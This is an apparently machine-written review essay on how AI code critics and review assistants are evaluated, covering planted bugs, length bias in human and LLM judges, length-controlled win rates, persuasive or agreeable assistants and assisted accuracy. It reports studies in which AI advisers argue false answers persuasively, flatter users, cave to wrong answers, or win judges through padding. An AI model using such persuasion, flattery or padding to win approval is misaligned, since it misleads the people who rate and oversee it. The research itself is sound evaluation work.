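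McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for RLHF. To find out, they would have had to collect ratings and train a separate model at each setting, which was too expensive. Their two main evaluation sets also contain only code with known bugs, so the published trade-off doesn't show how often CriticGPT would report problems in correct code.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* measured a similar trade-off between catches and false alarms by having an AI auditor read the same programs repeatedly. One reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings together caught 30.0% and flagged 16.0% of the correct programs at least once. Pooling 20 readings by auditors from three model families raised the catch rate by 18 points, to 48.2%, and the false-alarm rate by 20 points, to 36.0%.

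### Planted bugs can be harder or easier than natural ones

In the CriticGPT study, planted bugs were more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to catch. Both differences probably result largely from how the researchers collected the bugs. Contractors tried to plant bugs that a critic would sometimes miss, while a person had already caught every natural bug in the evaluation. Natural bugs that nobody had noticed could be much harder to catch than either kind.

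Training on planted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out types of error that were rare among them. As a result, without the search, it did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones when compared with ChatGPT. Its catch rate on planted bugs therefore overstates how much it finds in ordinary code. The selection of bugs may also have helped CriticGPT, since contractors chose many of them because ChatGPT sometimes missed them.

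Other ways of planting bugs make them too easy to catch. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of code that describes computer hardware. On the same designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs from AI-written code but only 9 of 504 bugs made by automatic edits, such as changing an operator. This is probably because an automatic edit changes one visible symbol, while an AI model's own bug is in code that looks right throughout. The models rejected 21% to 22% of the correct designs either way, so planting made no real difference to false alarms.

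*BugPilot* (2025) compared two ways of getting bugs from an AI coding agent. When the researchers told it to introduce a bug, the results were less varied and typically far simpler than real-world bugs. When they asked it to add a feature and kept the cases where it accidentally broke something, the bugs were harder for all three tested models to fix. Fixing a bug is a different task from noticing one during review, so the result may not apply completely to review.

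We can tell little about how hard an error is to find from whether it was planted or natural unless we also know how the evaluators made or chose it. For example, a test will be hard if a contractor discards the bugs that a critic always catches, but easy if a script creates the bugs by swapping plus for minus.

What counts as a natural error also depends on who decides. In *RTLReviewBench*, faults in the simulations used as ground truth made most models appear to miss 30% to 50% of one group of bugs. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* examined 57 defective programs that no auditor in its first three model families had flagged. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of them, the written specification didn't settle what the program should have done. A careful reviewer could hardly have caught those defects from the specification alone.

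### Preferred critiques and better revisions

Another way to score a critique is to revise the work with its help and see whether the work improves. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this as a training signal. Its method, RCO, has a model revise its answer several times after reading a critique, then rewards the critique by how often a judge model prefers the revised answers to the original.

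Three PhD students compared an RCO critic's critiques with those of three other models: the untrained version of the same small model, a version trained on an LLM judge's preferences between critiques, and a much larger untrained model. The critiques covered 200 answers in dialogue, summarization, question answering, mathematics and code. The students also compared the revisions that another model made after reading each critique. The preference rates below were calculated from the published wins, ties and losses against RCO.

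| Critic compared with RCO | Preference rate for its critiques | Preference rate for the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 34.5% | 38.8% |
| Small model, trained on critique preferences | 45.8% | 39.8% |
| Large model, untrained | 24.8% | 40.3% |

RCO beat all three of the other critics on both critiques and revisions. Among those three, the critic trained on preferences wrote clearly the most popular critiques, but they led to revisions no better than the rest. The large model's critiques were the least popular, yet the revisions that followed them did just as well. The rates for critiques span 21 percentage points, while those for revisions span less than two.

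The revision scores are also human preferences, so they don't show that the revised answers were correct. To check correctness, Yu and colleagues measured accuracy on ten benchmarks with known answers or tests. Training the small model on critique preferences changed the accuracy of the revised answers by less than half a point on five benchmarks. Results on the other five were mixed, with accuracy rising from 58.1% to 60.8% on one set of school mathematics problems and falling from 25.4% to 21.9% on a harder set. RCO raised accuracy on all ten benchmarks, reaching 71.0% and 32.3% on these two sets.

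The critic trained on preferences often wrote longer analyses with vague advice, and sometimes got things wrong. In one case it criticized the article instead of the summary. In another, it recommended citing academic studies, and the model revising the answer made up studies to cite. A human reader may appreciate a thorough discussion, but a small model that has to act on it needs specific instructions.

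The result has limits. The training preferences came from an LLM, and the revisions that people compared came from a small model that was already old in 2025. The three students also agreed less often about critiques (59% to 63% of the time) than about revisions (74% to 80%).

A later study, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026), nevertheless found something similar with different models. It replaced small critics with larger ones while keeping the model that revised the text the same. An LLM judge consistently scored the larger critics' comments higher, but on average the revisions improved little. The same critiques produced clearly better revisions when given to a larger reviser. The value of a critique therefore depends partly on who uses it. This probably applies to people too, though neither study had people do the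 revising. An expert might fix a bug after a one-line hint that wouldn't be enough for a beginner.

### When the two scores agree

On planted bugs, both models outperformed the contractors and training improved the critic, whether measured by ratings or by catches. However, the raters had a description of the bug when they chose, so their overall preference partly reflected whether the critique had caught it. This weakens the agreement between the two measures as support for using preference.

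A reference description of a bug makes it easy to verify the claim about that bug but helps little with the others. If raters only sometimes check claims, as in the earlier model, this would explain why they favoured models that caught the described bug even though those models invented more problems. But the raters may also have noticed the false claims and decided that catching a severe bug mattered more, which would often be reasonable. The preference rates can't distinguish between these explanations.

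Ratings and counts of errors found disagreed when they measured different things. In the 2022 experiment, raters judged single critiques, while the people catching errors chose from a list of them. In the revision studies, raters judged critiques they did not have to use. An evaluator can avoid both problems by showing raters the set of critiques a user would see and having the raters do the user's task.

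It is harder to know how much of CriticGPT's advantage would remain if raters had no description of the bug. McAleese and colleagues could have tested this by showing two groups of contractors the same critiques of the same code and giving only one group the description, but they did not report such a test.

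## Experiments on length: do raters reward longer text?

Raters who don't know where the bug is have to judge a critique partly by how it looks, including its length, which they can see before reading it. Favouring longer text is sometimes justified, since CriticGPT critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug. Length bias means favouring longer text more than its content warrants, so a test for it has to vary the length while keeping the content the same.

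### People rating padded critiques

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, tested the effect of length on human-written reviews. They took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and padded each by hand, for example by repeating the summary in other sections or copying in the paper's abstract. The average review grew from 268 words to 755 but made no new points. The 458 raters had all reviewed or overseen reviews for the conference, but not for these papers. Each received a paper and, at random, either the original review or the padded one.

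The reviews padded with nearly 500 words of filler scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, and the originals scored 3.73. If one score is drawn at random from each group, the padded review wins 64% of the time, counting ties as half a win. That would be a lead of about 100 points on the Elo scale.

Raters also scored four separate qualities, and padding raised all four scores. The effect was largest for coverage, meaning whether the review dealt with everything it should (71%), and smallest for whether the reviewer understood the paper (57%). This fits the earlier argument about omissions, since raters who don't know what a review is missing may judge its coverage by its length.

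The raters were volunteers with nothing at stake, and people who knew the papers better might have been harder to fool. The sample of ten reviews was also small. Ratings do reflect substance to some extent. Goldberg and colleagues cite an older study in which medical editors rated reviews of a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, and they gave somewhat higher ratings to reviews that reported more of the flaws.

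### People rating ordinary answers

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found the opposite preference when people compared two versions of a chatbot's answer side by side. They built the pairs as follows:

1. GPT-4o answered a question.
2. It rewrote the answer to exaggerate one feature. For length, the instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else.
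3. It rewrote the result again to remove the feature, here by making it shorter.

Raters compared the versions from steps 2 and 3. Both had been rewritten, so side effects of rewriting were less likely to favour one of them. The researchers made similar pairs for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per feature. Online workers voted on every feature except vagueness, which the researchers voted on themselves because the questions needed expertise.

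People preferred the longer answer in only 33.7% of the pairs that had a clear majority. This lean towards shorter answers is too strong to be chance, but individual votes were very noisy. The agreement score for length was 71.9%, below the 75% that three people choosing between the two answers at random would average, so a single vote is weak evidence about a particular pair.

The two experiments may disagree because Goldberg and colleagues' raters saw only one version, while a person who sees both can notice that the longer one adds nothing. The texts were also very different. Someone who asks a chatbot a one-sentence question may want a short answer, while an expert may expect a serious paper review to be long. Separating these explanations would require showing raters padded critiques side by side with the originals.

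Longer text can also make people more confident in a claim. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to judge how likely answers from three language models were to be correct. Each person saw 40 questions, and each answer came with an explanation. The median long explanation had between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one had between 24 and 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

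People were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after the bare answer. The evidence for both differences was strong, with Bayes factors (how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference) of 25 and over 100. But the extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by how often people were more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, and the data favoured no real difference between the two.

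Most participants couldn't check the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right only 33% of the time. This is close to the case in the earlier model where the rater never verifies anything. A critique argues for a claim, as an explanation does, so a long critique of unfamiliar code could plausibly have the same effect.

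Even when raters are experts, it can be hard to tell whether they are rewarding length, because longer work can also be better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare legal documents that an AI model had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers chose the better document 66.9% of the time. Scoring the documents against a list of criteria gave the right order only 54.2% of the time and took more than twice as long. This result favours preference measures, but Yang and colleagues caution that even raters who agree with one another may be relying on surface cues only loosely related to quality. If the better documents also tended to be longer, a preference for length could explain some of the lawyers' success.

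### LLM judges and reward models

The following experiments all used answers or summaries, not critiques. Their results still matter for review assistants because LLM judges often score critiques and critics such as CriticGPT are trained with reward models.

On Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, reward models scored the longer answer higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. Reward models also chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people did so in 20.9%. LLM judges chose flattering answers roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split. Reward models chose lists 89.5% of the time, but here people's preference was about as strong. Across all five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases, though some of that difference must be noise in the human votes.

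The researchers then retrained the reward models on examples in which the rejected answer was padded. The retrained models chose longer answers about 15 percentage points less often, but their disagreement with people over length fell by only 3.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Retraining can therefore remove much of a model's preference for long answers without clearly improving its predictions of which answer people prefer.

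A high win rate for longer text doesn't by itself show bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. But those words may have contained a useful fact. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of content by giving LLM judges two tests. In the first, the longer answer is a padded copy of the shorter one. In the second, the shorter answer is a truncated copy of the longer one, so the longer one is more complete. In the padding test, a Llama model favoured the padded answers (+0.44, where zero means no preference), while a Claude model slightly favoured the unpadded ones (−0.12). In the truncation test, both usually chose the complete answer, with accuracies of 0.88 and 0.96 respectively.

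Some reward models even penalize length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. Four chose the correct solution more often when it was concise than when it was verbose. One of these four chose it 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. After a correction for length, those rates were 81.9% and 75.5%. The fifth model, built on the small language model DeBERTa, chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. The correction lowered both rates to about 46%, so the model's apparent skill had come from favoring longer solutions.

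Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, offer an account of what LLM judges reward. They split the quality that decides a win rate into two parts:

- **Desirability** is how acceptable the answer is regardless of length, which depends on things like correctness, consistency and tone.
- **Information mass** is how much information the answer contains. They measure it by conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much the text adds given the question.

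Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare variants of its own answers with the originals. Pasting the same answer three times added no information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons, and detailed ones won 65.8%. The researchers conclude that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

That is probably part of the explanation, but the split is an assumption, and their measure of information rises steadily with word count. Pasting an answer three times is also very conspicuous padding, and smoother filler did persuade some of the judges in *Judging the Judges*. Critiques raise a further problem because entropy doesn't depend on truth. A critique with three invented bugs can have more information mass than one with a single real bug, and it loses desirability only if the judge notices that the bugs are invented.

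### Length-controlled win rates

An evaluator can adjust the judge's scores afterwards instead of retraining it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known method. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its scores used to be easy to manipulate. Against its own normal answers, the baseline model had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed.

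The method fits a logistic model to the judge's choices:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*m* + *l* + *d*))

Here *m* stands for the difference between the two models, *l* for the difference in length and *d* for the difficulty of the instruction. The length term flattens out, so going from 2,000 extra words to 3,000 has little effect. After fitting the model, the evaluator sets *l* to zero and recalculates the win rate as if both answers were equally long.

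Suppose a critic wins 70% of its comparisons. Its log-odds are ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. If the fitted length term contributes 0.6 of this, 0.25 remains, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.25) is about 56%. The critic is still ahead, but its lead over an even split has shrunk from 20 points to 6. (The real method makes the adjustment for each instruction and then averages.)

The correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The higher correlation makes sense if LLM judges favour length more than people do, but it doesn't show that the corrected scores are free of length bias, since Arena voters may have some too.

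Hu and colleagues examined how the correction affects a single model, GPT-4, when it answers at different lengths. They always compared these answers with GPT-4's normal answers, which average 364 words.

| Average length in words | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

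The correction removes most of the advantage of length up to about 700 words, then heavily penalizes the longest answers. Twenty-five people who work with language models also made the same kind of comparison. They preferred GPT-4's concise answers only 10.8% of the time. The judge's rate was 16.0% before the correction and 35.2% after it, much further from the human rate. For detailed answers, the human rate was 61.6%, and the judge's rate was 65.8% before the correction and 54.1% after it.

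These people seem to have wanted the content that the concise answers left out. When Hu and colleagues instead compared the concise answers with answers of similar length, people's preference for the concise ones rose to 29.6%, and the judge's rate was within about a point of that. Matching lengths before the comparison therefore brought the judge's rate closer to people's than correcting for length afterwards did, though it also changes the question that people are answering.

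The correction also has statistical weaknesses. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction needs both long and short outputs from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether it has them. If a critic always writes four paragraphs, its outputs provide almost no variation from which the regression can estimate the effect of length.

Cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters can also inflate its corrected win rate, because the regression then attributes the losses to length. This trick raised one win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%, and a safeguard that Dubois and colleagues added lowered it only to 12.2%. Review assistants could benefit from the same effect by accident, because a critic that finds nothing usually writes very little. If it misses many bugs, its losing critiques will mostly be short, and the correction may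 attribute those losses to length too.

### Separating padding from extra catches

The correction treats everything that comes with length as bias, which is a poor assumption for critiques. Suppose that in the worked example 0.4 of the length term came from real bugs that only the longer critique reported, and 0.2 from padding. Removing only the padding term would leave log-odds of 0.65, a win rate of about 66%. The full correction gives 56%, about ten points lower, because it also removes the credit for the real bugs.

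An evaluator can avoid this by controlling what the critiques contain. The earlier `/safedir` code has two faults, one involving similar folder names and the other symlinks. The evaluator could write a short critique of 40 words that reports only the folder-name fault, a padded one of 120 words that reports the same fault, and a full one of 120 words that reports both.

| Comparison | Length | Correct claims | What the preference measures |
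|---|---|---|---|
| Padded and short | Different | Same | Length bias |
| Full and padded | Same | Different | Reward for an extra catch |
| Full and short | Different | Different | A mixture of the two |

To measure length bias, an experiment must compare critiques of different lengths that make the same correct and false claims. Matching the number of correct claims isn't enough, because one critique might report two serious bugs and the other two typos. Comparing critiques of equal length tests whether raters reward catching more problems.

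In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) use both kinds of pair to train reward models on ordinary answers. They make longer and shorter variants by adding or removing filler, and check with a classifier that the meaning is unchanged. If a reward model changes its choice in more than half of the comparisons with these variants, they treat the original choice as biased by length. The same test would be inexpensive to run on an LLM judge that scores critiques. Goldberg and colleagues' trial made the padded-and-short comparison with human raters, though each rater saw only one of the two reviews. The trial didn't include a review that was as long as the padded one but reported an additional flaw, so it can't show whether 500 words of real criticism would have raised the score more than 500 words of filler.

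Evaluators who already have ratings could add terms for correct and false claims to the logistic model and set only the length term to zero. Dubois and colleagues note that their method extends to other features this way. But someone would first have to establish which claims are correct, which is most of the work of measuring precision.

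## Experiments on confidence and persuasion

Two critiques of equal length can describe the same bug with very different degrees of confidence. One might report that a check fails for `/safedir_private`, and the other that the check could perhaps have trouble with some folder names. A confident tone helps the rater if the critic sounds confident only when it is right. If the critic always sounds sure, its tone carries no information about accuracy but may still affect which critique the rater prefers.

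Some persuasion experiments ask people how much they like or trust a text. Others count how often people switch to the answer an adviser recommends, or how often they end up with the correct answer. This last measure is the closest to assisted accuracy. The choice of measure matters because an adviser who talks everyone into a false answer scores 100% on changed answers and 0% on correct ones.

### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

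Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the tone of answers from five language models. They gave the models a hidden instruction either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to sound cautious and uncertain, as if they didn't know the topic. They also collected baseline answers without either instruction. One group of paid online workers rated the answers' overall quality, and another group, instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked errors. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves.

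| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to workers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Someone relying on the workers would conclude that the assertive instruction halved the error rate. The researchers calculated their percentages from 60 answers or fewer per row, so the error rates are uncertain, and the researchers acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be due to chance.

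Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which probably explains why the researchers found fewer errors in them. The workers still marked more errors in the cautious answers than in the baseline answers.

This experiment measured both how much people liked the answers and whether they detected errors. Answers that sounded more assertive received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, a factual error that workers had noticed lowered the overall score by only 0.35 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.95 for a refusal to answer and 0.76 for a formatting error.

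Asking raters separately about accuracy did not remove the influence of their general impressions. When Hosking and colleagues showed workers an answer written for a different prompt, the workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also called it factually wrong more often, despite instructions to judge the facts regardless of the prompt. A rater impressed by a critique may likewise give it a high score for accuracy without checking its claims.

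A later experiment, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), varied the tone of AI explanations, some of which contained errors. Confident wording lowered people's odds of detecting an error by about 39%, and the effect was largest for omissions. Yet people's agreement with the explanations and their reported trust hardly changed, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports the opposite error, in which people dismiss a confident accusation that they should have accepted. A critique accuses the work of having a fault, so people could also reject some correct claims from a very confident critic.

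### Advisers with a record of being wrong

People who use a review assistant every day could learn how far to trust it, whatever its tone. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The adviser was instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, and could make things up. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

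The main measure, shown in the table, was how often participants switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. Participants in the first three experiments were undergraduates, and the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In some conditions, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment and participants | Correct answers shown? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
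|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 people, unsure of their final answer | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: 128 people, unsure of their final answer | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: 106 people, confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: 97 people, confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Participants learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they saw the correct answers. When they didn't see them, four wrong answers in a row from the adviser made no detectable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% could be chance). Even when they did, 61% of the unsure participants followed an adviser that had been wrong every time.

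Experiment 1 also shows how little changed answers can reveal about correctness. In the fifth conversation, people adopted the adviser's answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% of the time when it was false. About half had started with the correct answer, so the share who were right afterwards was roughly

0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × (100% − 82%) = 47%

compared with 51% before the conversation. Their average confidence in their answers, meanwhile, rose from 21% to 76%. An acceptance rate would have made this adviser look excellent.

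In Experiment 2, participants' ratings were slightly more informative than their behaviour. On a seven-point scale of how often the adviser said incorrect things, they gave 4.0 to the adviser that had always been wrong and 3.0 to the one that had always been right. They apparently had some sense of the difference but followed both advisers equally often. Asking users how often a review assistant is wrong might therefore reveal differences in accuracy that their acceptance of its comments doesn't.

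Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using paid online participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation. Across all conversations, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% when it was human. The difference was larger in first conversations where the adviser disagreed with the participant (83% for GPT-5 and 50% for humans).

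A good record increased the AI's persuasiveness more than that of human advisers. In the final conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the rates were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Human advisers may have gotten less credit for correct answers because they lacked the knowledge to explain them well. Trust in the AI started high and mostly fell when participants saw it make mistakes.

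Developers will probably learn an assistant's precision faster than its catch rate, because false claims are easier to check than omissions. Jones and colleagues did not test whether a published figure works as well as seeing the mistakes.

The advisers were deliberately persuasive, which a normal review assistant doesn't have to be, and the questions were chosen to provoke discussion. The percentages show what a fluent model can do when it argues for a false answer, but they don't measure how often ordinary critiques mislead people.

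### When true claims had an advantage

The theory of debate described earlier depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth. Jones and colleagues found some support for this. In the final conversations of Experiment 4, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one. The AI's rates were 78% and 63%, a smaller difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

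In pooled conversations from the experiments where the truth of the answer didn't depend on the adviser's record, the AI succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 71% with false ones. Jones and colleagues estimate that this advantage for true answers was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident and 17 points for those who had been 90% confident.

Most of the difference came from people who already had the right answer. The AI talked them out of it 82% of the time at 50% confidence and 60% of the time at 90% confidence.

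Discussion also seems to have helped people separate true answers from false ones, but it made the false answers more persuasive too. In Experiment 3, some participants received only a one-line hint stating the AI's answer, without the reasons and replies of a conversation. Among people who didn't see the correct answers, the hints persuaded 25% when true and 32% when false during the first four rounds, compared with 81% and 48% for conversations.

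This favours critiques that explain their claims over critiques that only give a verdict. An ordinary critique gives reasons but usually doesn't answer questions, so it falls between a hint and a conversation. The AI advisers explicitly gave up their position in 8.0% of the conversations where they argued for a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they argued for a true one. A rater reading a finished critique can't get the AI to give up its position in this way.

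AI advisers had about 2.5 times the odds of success when they flattered the participant in their opening message, after adjusting for features of the participant's own first message. Jones and colleagues caution that they didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

### Agreeable assistants and writing feedback

An assistant can also win approval by agreeing with people. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. They told the objective version to prioritize accuracy and challenge mistakes. They told two others to agree with and reassure the user, one mildly and the other strongly. The default version received no special instructions.

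All four were 53% to 54% accurate on ordinary knowledge questions, but they differed greatly when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, as the first column below shows. The other columns come from a study in which people revised emails with the assistant's feedback.

| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Average words added to the email | Average gain in quality, on a scale of 0–5 |
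|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 14.7 | 0.34 |
| Default | 59.6% | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| Mildly agreeable | 44.7% | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| Strongly agreeable | 8.7% | 8.8 | 0.24 |

Naveed and Fain measured how much people liked the assistant in a separate study, where 200 paid participants discussed topics such as a four-day working week. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. People also found it less respectful than any other version. Making the already agreeable default more agreeable did not significantly raise its ratings.

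The accuracy scores come from benchmarks, and the discussion topics had no correct answers, so these results do not show that people prefer wrong answers. The objective version was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise, and participants may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement. Testing that explanation would require an assistant that challenges mistakes just as firmly but in a warmer tone.

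The writing study is closer to the work of a review assistant. Its 198 participants each drafted two emails, asked one version of the AI for feedback at least twice and revised the drafts themselves. An LLM judge graded the emails without knowing which version had helped. Participants added more words after objective feedback than after mildly agreeable feedback, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between the four groups.

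The emails may have been too easy to reveal a difference, since 64% of participants described their English writing as advanced. The study didn't measure how much participants liked their feedback or how many faults the assistant pointed out, so it can't show whether the people who were happiest with their feedback received the best advice.

A benchmark in the same paper suggests how agreeableness could affect reviews. The models commented on arguments, mathematical work and poems, sometimes after the user had said "I really like" the work. Another AI model compared the feedback given with and without this remark. Excluding ties, it judged the feedback with the remark to be more positive 94.7% of the time for the default version and 65.2% of the time for the objective version. A developer who expresses pride in flawed code might therefore get a kinder review, although kinder feedback can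 still mention every fault.

### Advice people liked and advice that helped

*It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) measured preferences and correct answers in the same task. The 98 paid participants judged whether each of 40 claims was true and could ask for advice before finalizing each answer. The researchers wrote the advice in eight styles, using each style for five claims. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, and ranked the styles at the end.

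Advice raised average accuracy from 56% to 72%, but the gains varied widely with the style of the advice. A plain statement of the key evidence and a step-by-step explanation helped most, with the explanation raising accuracy by about 22 percentage points. Participants' favourite style surrounded the evidence with distracting context. Some described it as quick and uncomplicated, but its gain of about 10 points was not statistically significant.

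Advice in the form of probing questions brought no improvement and took people about 18 seconds longer per claim than plain evidence, yet people's preference rankings didn't clearly separate the two styles. Preference was more useful for identifying the weaker styles at the bottom of the rankings. One of the two least popular styles presented evidence and then raised doubts about how to interpret it, which brought no significant gain. The other was designed to mislead people and brought only a modest gain.

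Participants ranked the step-by-step explanation about as highly as the plain evidence, even though it took about 12 seconds longer. A critique that explains how `/safedir_private` gets past the check may therefore be more useful than the question "Have you considered other folder names?" alone, and no less popular.

Confidence rose after every style of advice, including those that didn't improve accuracy. A style that inserted absurd statements raised accuracy by about 18 points. The absurd statements may have made people read more critically, but 26 of the 40 claims were false, so advice that made people suspicious of everything would also have raised their scores. Each claim also appeared with only one style, so some differences between styles may be due to the claims. A fairer test would use equal numbers of true and false claims and rotate the styles across claims.

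### Who people think wrote it

A label can change how people judge the same text. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 paid participants to rate the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. Different groups saw different labels for who wrote the comments, but people had written all of them with help from AI.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when labelled as written by a human and 3.37 when labelled as written by a human with AI assistance. They averaged 2.53 with an AI label and 2.40 with no label. Ratings of sound comments hardly changed. The human labels therefore made people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, and the gap between ratings of sound and fallacious comments shrank from about 1.4 points to about half a point.

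The main measure was how well people's judgements matched the known fallacies, which is closer to measuring correct answers than liking or changed answers. Participants also reported more trust in the supposed human authors. The LLM judges showed no significant differences between any two labels, although they varied in how strictly they rated the comments.

These results are compatible with Jones and colleagues' finding that AI advisers were more persuasive than people. Jones and colleagues gave the advisers no labels and let each write its own arguments, while Nahar and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only the label. An AI can write more persuasive text than a person, and a label identifying it as an AI can still count against it.

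Evaluators can hide who wrote each critique, as McAleese and colleagues did when comparing CriticGPT with human reviewers, but raters may still be able to tell. In Jones and colleagues' unlabelled conversations, 94% of people who had talked to the AI correctly guessed that it was an AI. Participants may have been inclined to guess AI anyway, since 53% of those who had talked to a human also did so. An evaluator could ask raters to guess who wrote each critique and check whether their guesses predict their preferences.

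### Paid and expert raters

Paying people did not prevent these effects. Hosking and colleagues paid workers 60 pence to check a pair of answers for errors, and median pay was over £13 an hour. This implies workers typically spent less than three minutes per pair, which leaves little time to check facts. Pay that depended on correct judgements might produce more careful checking. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and incentivized raters but did not test whether this removes the effect of tone.

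Expert raters are probably harder to mislead about subjects they know well. Jones and colleagues' results suggest this, since people who were confident and correct resisted false answers more often. But confidence in a quiz answer is a poor proxy for professional knowledge, and even an experienced programmer may have to review code that uses an unfamiliar library. Experts also disagree about some errors. Nahar and colleagues note that trained annotators often disagreed about whether a comment in their source dataset contained a fallacy.

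In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants, who have more relevant experience than most online workers, used an AI system that checked student work against a list of requirements. They found it easy to correct the system when it wrongly reported that something was missing, but harder to notice when it wrongly marked a requirement as satisfied. The study therefore recommends making the AI stricter, which makes sense when a knowledgeable person will check every complaint.

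## Experiments that check whether assisted people judge correctly

Assisted accuracy measures how often people judge correctly with an assistant's help. It therefore captures both the benefit lost when readers ignore a correct critique and the harm done when they believe a false one. Preference rates and catch rates miss both effects.

Evaluators should compare the accuracy of assisted people with that of the assistant alone, as well as with that of people working alone. If an assistant's verdicts are right 80% of the time and the people using it are right 77% of the time, those people would be more accurate if they accepted every verdict without checking it.

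### What the average can hide

Assisted accuracy averages over two kinds of item. If the model is right on a share *a* of the items, then

assisted accuracy = *a* × *R* + (1 − *a*) × *W*

where *R* is people's accuracy on the items the model gets right and *W* is their accuracy on the items it gets wrong. Following good advice raises *R*, and following bad advice lowers *W*.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and people working alone correctly judge 70% of both the right and the wrong answers. That is 56 of the 80 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones, or 70 in total. With the model's advice, they correctly judge 72 of the right answers but only 5 of the wrong ones. Their total rises to 77, but they catch 9 fewer of the model's mistakes, so the advice makes them worse at their job if that job is to catch those mistakes. Researchers call this over-reliance.

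### Two kinds of help on safety tasks

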